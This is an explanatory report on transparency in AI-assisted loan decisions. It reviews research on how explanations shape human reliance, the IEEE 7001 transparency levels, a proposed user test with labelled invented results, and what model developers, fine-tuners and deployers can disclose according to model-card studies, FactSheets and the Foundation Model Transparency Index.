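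Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Haag measured how accurately people classified cases, not whether they could dispute an entry or plan a new application, so these results aren't a good reason to remove the counterfactuals from the refusal notice.

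*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites another meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. It argues that this result comes from too little attention to how people learn. Bansal and colleagues' participants, who did outperform both, found out after every answer whether they were right. Loan officers seldom find out whether they were right to refuse an applicant.

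### Where explanations helped

Explanations can help people reject bad advice when they know enough to recognise a mistake. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers about book reviews improved participants' accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. A loan officer can probably recognise a bad explanation about payslips more easily than one about how shopping habits predict default.

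*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments, one with 146 people assessing loan applications and one with 96 assessing job candidates. Participants saw either the factors behind one recommendation or a more general summary of the model's rules. When the AI was right, seeing the factors raised the odds of a correct decision by 46 per cent compared with seeing the summary. The AI's stated confidence had a larger effect, with high confidence nearly tripling the odds.

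When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explaining the particular case reduced copying of the wrong answer from about 28 to 11 per cent among people who are less inclined towards effortful thinking, but increased it from 17 to about 24 per cent among those who enjoy such thinking. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 133 decisions, and the paper's regression table implies much higher rates of copying for the hiring task. It is still a good reason for the lender to check whether an average result hides opposite effects on different readers.

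### Explanations written by language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) |
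|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

An explanation increased participants' agreement with an answer by 11 percentage points when the answer was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so participants' overall accuracy rose from 44.5 to 47.7 per cent. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy while misleading more of the people who receive a wrong answer and making them more confident in it. For example, an officer could refuse an applicant because of a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation.

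Sources alone raised accuracy further, to 52.6 per cent, although participants opened them only about a quarter of the time. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so agreement rates may be quite different on everyday questions. For the lender, the closest equivalent to a source is a quoted passage from the applicant's letter.

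Another problem with displayed reasoning is that readers rarely notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written chain of reasoning about whether some behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and edited others to omit an important step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail.

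| Reasoning that people read | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Step left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5 per cent of readers reported an error where there was none, the missing step raised the share reporting an error by only about 24 percentage points. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, but hardly changed how much they trusted the AI. Their trust was closely related to whether they agreed with its verdict.

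Moral questions are a hard case because readers can't look up the answer. An officer can compare the model's reasoning with the applicant's letter, but would struggle to notice that the reasoning omits a colleague's note, so the lender still needs to run the model with and without the note.

People rate shortened reasoning as easier to understand. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked 100 people to rate one of four kinds of text. The raw reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 for comprehensibility, while summaries and the other alternatives scored between 4.27 and 4.56. But these ratings don't show whether readers of a summary would find more errors. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who searched long reasoning for mistakes felt overloaded and asked for shorter texts with the assumptions highlighted. Highlighting can help people recognise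 correct answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive, according to research cited in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

Results on prediction are also mixed. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that models' explanations helped users predict how the models would summarise news, but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used other models as readers. The explanations of two untrained models did not help these readers predict the models' answers. After training, the explanations helped weaker readers but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A lender can cheaply use a model to screen drafts of its notice,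 but the model's success doesn't show that applicants will understand it.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets levels of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has separate scales from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level requires a particular feature, and an assessor determines whether the system demonstrably has it. The draft covers loan recommendation systems, but the paper illustrates the levels with robots, so the lender has to adapt them.

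At level 4 for users, a robot needs a function that answers "what would you do if … ?" The lender could build a web page where applicants enter different incomes, debts or missed payments and see the resulting score. An applicant who entered debts of €12,000 would see a score of 350 and learn that an officer would decide the application.

At level 4 for accident investigators, the system must keep a dated log of inputs and outputs in a standard format, along with its high-level decisions and the reasons for them. The lender's record of the refusal already contains most of this, but it would also need the points each factor added or removed and the officer's reason. If the log recorded only that the officer upheld the refusal, it would reach level 3 at best.

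The refused applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups, although the web page would make them a user. The draft also treats a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a buyer should ask what level it reaches for each group, not just whether it complies. Because the assessor only checks that the feature exists, the lender's web page could reach level 4 even if no applicant could work out how to use it.

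### A test the lender could run

The lender could test its notice on 200 people who have recently applied for credit elsewhere. It would give the new notice to a randomly chosen half and its old letter to the rest. The old letter states the score and lists "missed payments, income, debts" without figures, dates or sources.

Each person would receive the files of two invented applicants in random order. One file would contain another person's missed payment, along with papers that prove the mistake, and the other would be correct. For each file, the person would say which entry is wrong, if any, and what the applicant should do next, then predict the outcome if the applicant had smaller debts. The answer options should include "I cannot determine", as in the tasks in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), so that people don't have to guess. A small payment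 for each correct answer would encourage effort. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which participants earned $0.25 per correct judgement and half of the AI's answers were wrong by design.

The number of participants depends on how small an improvement the lender wants to detect. If p₁ is the share of people who would find the error with the old letter and p₂ the share with the new notice, each group needs about

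n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. For an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent, n is 95, so 100 people per group are enough. For an improvement from 40 to 50 per cent, the lender would need 385 per group.

The lender should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to choose marks that the notice already meets. The results here are invented.

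| Measure | Old letter (of 100) | New notice (of 100) | Pass mark for the new notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the wrong entry | 41 | 62 | At least 50, and significantly more than the old letter |
| Disputed an entry in the correct file | 12 | 14 | At most 20 |
| Chose a step that would get the entry corrected | 35 | 58 | At least 50 |
| Predicted the effect of smaller debts | 30 | 47 | At least 50 |
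| Felt well informed | 71 | 74 | None |

The new notice helped 21 more people in a hundred find the error (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 7 to 35) and hardly increased unfounded disputes. If the lender had asked only how informed people felt, it would have seen almost no difference between the two notices.

Real applicants may do worse, because nobody tells them to look for a mistake. After introducing the notice, the lender should therefore track how many refused applicants dispute an entry and how many of them turn out to be right. It should test its officers separately, with recommendations that are sometimes wrong. If 12 officers each judge 40 files, the 480 decisions provide less information than 480 decisions by different people, because each officer's decisions tend to reflect the same habits.

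The notice failed the prediction test. It states that debts of €10,000 would have been low enough for approval, but 53 of the 100 readers couldn't work out what would happen at €12,000. The lender could add that any debts above €10,000 would leave the score below 360 if the income and missed payment stayed the same. It could then test the new wording on people who haven't seen the old one.

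## What different practitioners can realistically provide

The lender could write and test its notice because it had trained the scorecard itself and kept the records. An organisation that buys or adapts a model depends on others for some of the information an applicant or auditor might request. When it replies "we can't tell you that", it may be withholding the information, another company may have it, or there may be no current method for producing it. A buyer can challenge a refusal or require disclosure in the contract, but neither will yield a readable list of the criteria a large neural network has learned, because current methods can't produce one.

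The table sorts the six objects for four kinds of practitioner. Stated criteria are those that people set, and learned criteria come from training.

| Practitioner | Has and can disclose | Could obtain by contract | Will not: has it, but has reasons to withhold it | Cannot: no present method produces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own small model | Decision-making process, criteria, reasoning, input data, hyperparameters, a datasheet on the training data | Details of how a credit bureau matched a record | Exact weights, past borrowers' records | Nothing, if the model is a readable formula |
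| Fine-tunes someone else's model | Decision-making process, stated criteria, input data, written reasoning, its own hyperparameters, a datasheet on its own examples | The original model's training data and hyperparameters | Prompts, fine-tuning methods, customers' letters | Learned criteria in readable form, a complete account of the reasoning |
| Uses a model through an interface | Decision-making process, stated criteria, the input data it sent | Full written reasoning, text the supplier added to the input, information on training data and hyperparameters | Its system prompt | Learned criteria in readable form, a complete account of the reasoning |
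| Develops large general-purpose models | Stated criteria, such as a behaviour specification, and a general description of training | Deployers' decision-making processes and input data | Sources of training data, hyperparameters, full written reasoning | Learned criteria in readable form, a complete account of the reasoning |

### Training a small model

A team that trains its own scorecard has all six objects, so its obstacles are mostly time, money and other people's interests. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about their work with AI. Transparency or explainability came up in 18 of the interviews. One interviewee thought developers should be open about how they prepared the data, applied the algorithm and even tuned the hyperparameters.

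Some projects used proprietary data that the team couldn't release, and some clients wanted to approve papers before publication. One interviewee explained that teams often keep their code private because publishing it means cleaning it up and maintaining it, and usually lowers its commercial value. One team had dealt with these obstacles in its first negotiations with clients by telling them that the agency measures its performance partly by publications.

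Another interviewee suggested releasing synthetic data with the same statistical properties as the real records. Outsiders could then run the lender's training code without seeing anybody's debts, but they couldn't use the synthetic data to check how many self-employed borrowers the lender had removed.

A team that trains its own model can also decide how much it will be able to explain. One interviewee reported choosing an explainable model that performed slightly worse, because the reasoning behind the better model's predictions would have been harder to convey. At a first meeting about a medical system, the people present wanted to see the risk profiles behind the patients' scores, and nobody asked how accurate the algorithm was.

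Some interviewees disagreed. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a second paper on the same interviews, quotes one who considered explainability "just a temporary thing until people know it works". This may be true of a system whose mistakes soon become obvious, but wrongful loan refusals usually stay hidden. The paper also quotes a recommendation to keep old versions of complex systems and a log that nobody can alter after something goes wrong. All these accounts come from one research agency in early 2021, and a commercial lender may feel less pressure to publish.

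In *AI Ethics*, Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022) surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries. More of them agreed that transparency was important (77.8 per cent) than said so of any other principle, but 81.8 per cent saw a lack of ethical knowledge as an obstacle to putting such principles into practice. A small team may therefore benefit more from a good template than from another statement of values.

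The usual template is the model card, a short document that describes a model's training, uses and limits. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

| Section of the card | Share of cards that had it |
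|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% |
| Limitations | 17.4% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% |

Of the completed training sections, 39.5 per cent covered hyperparameters and 32.7 per cent covered training data, which is only about 29 and 24 per cent of all model cards. Yet a team that has just trained a model has its settings in the code, and software can copy such details into the card automatically. Tools for building models apparently generated 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact.

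Lack of time is a poor reason for not providing a model card. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers may also benefit from providing cards. However, an outsider can't add facts that the developer never recorded or published.

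The later *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same site and found that over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but more than 80 per cent contained nothing on interpretability. A sample of 100 can't show how much practice has changed since 2022, but it suggests that developers report figures they already have and leave out how the model reaches its answers, which is harder to describe.

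### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose the lender downloads an open-weight language model and trains it further on 5,000 old letters, each with a loan officer's judgement. The lender has the letters, its own settings and the full written reasoning, but it knows only what the developer published about the original training. Someone who downloads a model usually accepts a standard licence without negotiating a contract, so the lender's best chance of learning more about that training is to choose a model with published data and settings, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus, before fine-tuning. Switching later would mean repeating the fine-tuning and the tests.

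The lender also can't tell from the weights which of the model's behaviors came from the letters used to fine-tune it, but it can give the original and fine-tuned versions the same letters and compare the results. If only the fine-tuned version treats a temporary contract as a bad sign, that behavior probably came from the lender's own examples. If both do, it comes at least partly from data the lender may never have seen.

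Fine-tuned models often share documents with the models they come from, which makes it easy to misread what a developer has disclosed. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) scored 26 models that can write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including licensing, privacy and fair wages. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the model cards alone, and 2.82 when they followed the cards' links to papers and other documents. In one misreading, an automated tool listed the energy use of a version of OLMo 2 as missing even though it had found the paper that gives the figure, 131 megawatt-hours.

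A buyer should therefore follow the links before concluding that a developer has refused to answer. But a linked document may describe a different model or version, and Xu and colleagues found cases where evidence was attributed to the wrong one as a result. When the lender documents its own model, it should name the exact version it started from and say which linked documents apply to that version.

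Companies that build on other people's models often say they don't have the information. GovAI, a coalition of American state and local governments, uses *FactSheets* to ask AI vendors 23 open-ended questions about their products. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. On training data, 22 FactSheets got the lowest of three possible scores and ten got the middle one.

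Some vendors built their products on GPT-4 or a similar model and could not see its training data, licensing arrangements or internal workings. Kuehnert and colleagues call this "an inability—not unwillingness" to disclose. Several interviewees suggested adding standard answers for common models to the form, so that each vendor wouldn't have to explain the same gap.

This accounts for only some of the missing information. One vendor wrote that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods", and another wrote that customers' staff had trained the model. A company that collected a dataset presumably knows where it came from, even if it knows nothing about the underlying model. A buyer should ask about the vendor's own data separately, so that the vendor can't use its supplier's secrecy to avoid the question.

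### Using a model through an interface

A lender that sends letters to a supplier's model over the internet knows much less about the model, but it still controls its own decision-making process, which no other company can describe for it. One CSIRO interviewee had built a system that made recommendations using criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored the recommendations and used other criteria. The developer's documentation could have described the system accurately and still misled anyone who wanted to know how the client made its decisions.

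The lender could also provide its system prompt, though deployers may be reluctant to publish theirs. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that their prompts and fine-tuning methods were competitive assets. "That's our edge", one said. Another worried that "everything's FOIAed", meaning competitors could use freedom of information laws to obtain anything a vendor sends to a public agency.

That is a good reason to check what a public body must release before sending it a complete prompt, but it doesn't justify withholding every instruction. Publishing an instruction to ignore nationality, or to refer anyone with a serious illness to an officer, would help competitors very little. The lender can publish the instructions that affect how it treats people and keep the rest of the wording private.

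For everything else, the lender depends on its contract with the supplier. Besides the full written reasoning and a record of any changes that the supplier makes to its input, it should ask for:

- notice before the model changes, and access to the old version while applicants can still appeal
- a statement of whether the supplier trains its models on customers' letters
- the name of whoever has any information that the supplier says it lacks.

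The last of these comes from the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large AI companies. Since 2025, a developer can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the company it depends on for it. A developer generally also gets the point if it clearly states that a contract forbids disclosure. The same rule would help the lender, because it can check a claim like "our cloud provider has the energy figures" but not "we can't share that."

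Deployers publish little unless they are required to. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. They found none from 32 of the 100 largest, and estimated that 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest had acknowledged none. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly. But naming a risk takes much less effort than explaining how a decision was made, so few applicants can expect deployers to publish that explanation voluntarily.

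### Developing large general-purpose models

The developer of a large model has the training data, the hyperparameters and, in most cases, the model's full written reasoning, but it usually doesn't know what a deployer did with an answer. For example, if a lender uses the model when reviewing a refused loan application, the developer's servers may process the applicant's letter, but only the lender knows why its officer upheld the refusal.

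The 2025 edition of the index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

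The average score in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This December 2025 edition is the latest on the center's website.

| Area | What it covers | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size, languages, subjects, outside access | 15% |
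| Usage data | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Compute | Hardware, training time, energy | 26% |
| Data acquisition | Public, licensed, user and synthetic sources | 31% |
| Model information | Size, architecture, models it derives from | 38% |
| Model behaviour policy | Permitted behaviour, system prompt, intermediate text | 67% |
| Acceptable use policy | What users may do, and enforcement | 69% |
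| Downstream mitigations | Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Developers tell people far more about how to use a model than about what went into it. Rules for users take little effort to publish and may protect the developer if somebody misuses the model, while details of the training data could help rights holders sue the developer.

IBM met every indicator on the resources used to build its model, including the data, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. Wan and colleagues infer from this range that transparency depends largely on what companies choose to do. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose all this information. But IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, including $2 million spent searching for good hyperparameters, and a company that spends many times more on a model may have more to lose by publishing the same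 details.

None of the indicators specifically covers hyperparameters. The closest is whether the developer has released code that lets others train and run the model, which only IBM had done.

Companies also differed in how they explained their refusals. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and keeping it secret protected its competitive position. That may be a good reason in some cases, but readers can't tell which. Google was more specific on some points. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in that data, and that competitors or bad actors could work out its methods by combining exact compute and parameter figures with other facts.

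Google's argument about combined figures is a reasonable objection to publishing all of them exactly. It is a weaker objection to publishing a range, and weaker still to giving the figures to an authority that must keep them confidential. Both companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft, so security concerns don't always prevent a useful public summary.

Business buyers may influence how much AI companies disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that also run consumer apps. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks. Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, so a lender still has to compare individual suppliers.

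Newer laws on training data have changed what some developers publish since these scores were compiled. Companies also increasingly share information privately, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. Private disclosure can serve an authority or a large customer well, but it doesn't help an applicant who never sees the information.

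### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The drop of 17 points exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. Another 36 were revisions, combinations or parts of earlier ones, and 55 were new. Some changes made points harder to earn. For example, a company could previously get a point by vaguely describing several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list those it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

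The set of companies changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which the index scored for the first time in 2025, averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, but individual changes varied widely. IBM rose by 31 points and Mistral fell by 37. Mistral's fall is partly due to changes in how it was assessed. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the index scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

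Companies that write their own reports can include facts they have never published elsewhere. For 59 per cent of the indicators on resources, only these companies earned a point. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

Comparisons of individual facts are more convincing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information for its newer model. These are clear declines in transparency, though a few examples can't show how large the overall change was.

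The choice of documents to review can reverse the apparent trend in disclosure. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases of code models and counted the large changes in disclosure. Using only the model cards, they found 14 declines and 7 improvements. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements. A buyer who compares two versions of a supplier's model should therefore check whether the supplier has moved information to another document rather than removed it.

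### Sales brochure or starting point?

The FactSheets support the suspicion that voluntary documents are mostly marketing. Vendors did best at explaining intended use and its limits, on which 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score. But 21 gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. One vendor that gave a figure claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test. Another answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time it takes to write reports.

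Vendors were open about wanting publicity from the FactSheets. GovAI publishes many of the completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to use the registry to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers encouraged promotional answers. A finance specialist at a city government didn't want technical details and only wanted to know how a product would solve the problem.

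The interviews also support the more favourable view that a FactSheet is useful because it starts a conversation. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship", knew the questions weren't a trap, and gave an imperfect answer that the two sides could discuss. Even a vague answer can lead to a better question. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who the reviewers are, what they check and how often they overrule the system.

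The evidence for the marketing view is stronger. It comes from documents that two researchers scored against published criteria, while the evidence for the benefits of conversation comes from what 19 people said, many of them from organisations in the coalition. The researchers were volunteers in the coalition and worked with its leaders. They did not test whether agencies that used FactSheets bought better systems than those that didn't. Kuehnert and colleagues advise GovAI not to certify a product's quality from its FactSheet alone, and they expect good oversight to require independent audits, pilots or tests as well.

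Both views can be right, because a voluntary document is much more useful to a lender before it signs the contract than to a refused applicant afterwards. A document written to sell a product may still help the lender, which can ask further questions and refuse to sign. By the time the applicant reads it, the lender has already chosen its supplier, and the supplier has no reason to answer the applicant's questions.

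If a supplier claims 90 per cent accuracy, the lender can ask which letters it tested the model on, how many, and what kinds of mistake the model made. If the supplier won't answer, the lender can try the model on 200 of its own old letters that officers have already checked carefully. Suppose the model overlooks savings in 30 of the 100 letters that mention them. The lender then knows not to rely on the answer "no savings" until an officer has read the letter, and it has its own error rate to show to auditors and applicants.
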